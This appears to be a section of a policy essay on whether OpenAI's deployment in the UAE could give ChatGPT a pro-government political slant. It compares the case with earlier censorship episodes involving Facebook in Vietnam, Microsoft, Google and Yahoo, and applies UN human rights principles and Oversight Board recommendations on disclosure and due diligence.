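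A company can slow this down with a rule it announces in advance. After the outcry over Zhao's blog, Microsoft said it would remove a blog only if the government sent a legally binding notice or the blog broke Microsoft's terms. It would block legally restricted content only in the country concerned, and tell users why. Nina Wu then spent months blogging on Microsoft's service about the detention of her brother, a film-maker, and her blog stayed up. Other bloggers still reported removals, but a similar rule would help OpenAI a good deal, because the UAE would have to name the law that obliges a chatbot to support the monarchy.

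Gulf investment makes it harder for OpenAI to refuse the UAE's political demands. Amnesty International made a similar point about Facebook's revenue in Vietnam, and OpenAI has Emirati shareholders as well as Emirati customers. But Facebook complied with Vietnam's censorship demands even though Vietnam had no stake in the company, and Google gave up Dragonfly, its planned censored search engine for China, despite a market of more than 750 million internet users. Abu Dhabi also stands to lose money if a scandal damages OpenAI. The investment is a reason to want OpenAI to put its limits in writing before the next funding round.

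OpenAI has promised "democratic AI", which includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Albergotti writes that AI companies don't make grand pronouncements about democracy the way social media companies used to, but OpenAI made this one in the same programme that brought it to Abu Dhabi. On chips, security and trade, it may be better for democracies if the Emirati government runs on American models rather than Chinese ones, as OpenAI's defenders could argue. That doesn't help a resident who asks about a political trial and gets the prosecution's account of it.

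### Will states find AI harder to control than social media?

Albergotti thinks they will, because people can run and share small open models.

This is probably right about determined individuals. Vietnam could pressure Facebook because Facebook depended on local servers and revenue. Once a model has been downloaded to someone's phone, it needs neither and works offline, and its developer can't withdraw it or change its answers even if a government demands it.

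Most people aren't determined enough to look for an uncensored alternative. More than 70 per cent of Vietnam's population still used Facebook in 2023, after years of censorship, because their friends and customers were there. Albergotti expects AI companies to do plenty of business with people who only want to get work done. These people have little reason to install a second chatbot for politics and are the least likely to notice a slant in the first.

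A chatbot on a phone also lacks the audience that made Facebook politically dangerous. Hoang Thi Minh Hong used Facebook to recruit members for a climate group in Ho Chi Minh City. After the group appeared on a government blacklist, its reach fell from thousands of users to a handful, Hong told The Washington Post. A private model could have written Hong's posts but not distributed them. In the UAE, the cybercrime law applies once someone publishes a chatbot's answer on social media.

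Offline models also have weaknesses. They have no information about events after their training, so someone who wants to know about last night's missile strike has to go online, where the state can filter what they find. Many of the strongest are Chinese and have their own political limits, and any model can absorb state propaganda from its training data. As one remedy, Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning specialist at Esade Business School, suggested in Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state story as thousands of independent sources.

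Albergotti's forecast therefore seems too optimistic about the public as a whole. A government doesn't need to stop every dissident from running a free model if most people use the chatbot it prefers.

### What human rights standards would require

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out how companies should avoid and repair harm to people's rights. They aren't legally binding but are the usual standard for judging a company in OpenAI's position. The Oversight Board applies two of them to AI models. Under Principle 23, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when other requirements conflict with them. Under Principle 19, companies are responsible for addressing harm directly linked to them through a business relationship. For OpenAI, that would include harm from what G42 and Emirati ministries do with its model.

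Principle 23 applies to the UAE's law against insulting the president. The Board notes that laws punishing criticism of the authorities are incompatible with the international covenant that protects free expression. If OpenAI has to comply with such a law, it should do so as narrowly as it can, for instance by declining the joke only in the UAE and explaining why. But no law requires OpenAI to adapt ChatGPT to the government's political line, so OpenAI would be following a customer's wish and couldn't cite a conflicting requirement as a reason.

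Under Principle 19, OpenAI couldn't treat a political slant in the chatbot as solely G42's responsibility. OpenAI's responsibility would be clearest if its own engineers trained the slant into the model.

The Board also wants AI companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for likely harm before and after release and acting on what they find. Its specific requests would change a good deal about the UAE version:

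| The Board's request | What OpenAI would have to do |
|---|---|
| Disclose government requests that affect a model's output at any stage, including fine-tuning, and explain the response | State whether the UAE asked for a political line and what OpenAI answered |
| Publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law | List in advance what it will refuse to build for any government |
| Tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer | Give notices for informal requests too, not only for legal ones |
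| Find and fix restrictive speech norms that a model has learned by accident | Test answers about the UAE in Arabic and English, before and after tuning |
| Document risks for business and government customers | Give ministries a written account of the model's limits and known slants |

The request about informal pressure matters most here, because a hope that the chatbot will support the monarchy is the kind of pressure that never becomes a legal order.

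Disclosure has not stopped Meta's restrictions in Vietnam from growing, though the company has reported them since 2017. Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect* reports that the big platforms consistently comply with over 90 per cent of Vietnamese takedown requests. The published figures still let outsiders see the trend and complain about it, which nobody can yet do for ChatGPT.

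Due diligence should also cover what officials type into the chatbot. Yahoo kept Chinese users' email on servers in China, and data it gave the police helped convict at least four people. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2006 that companies should store user data outside countries that prosecute peaceful speech. OpenAI lets organisations store data inside the UAE, so the most exposed users are employees, students and civil servants whose employer or university chose that option.
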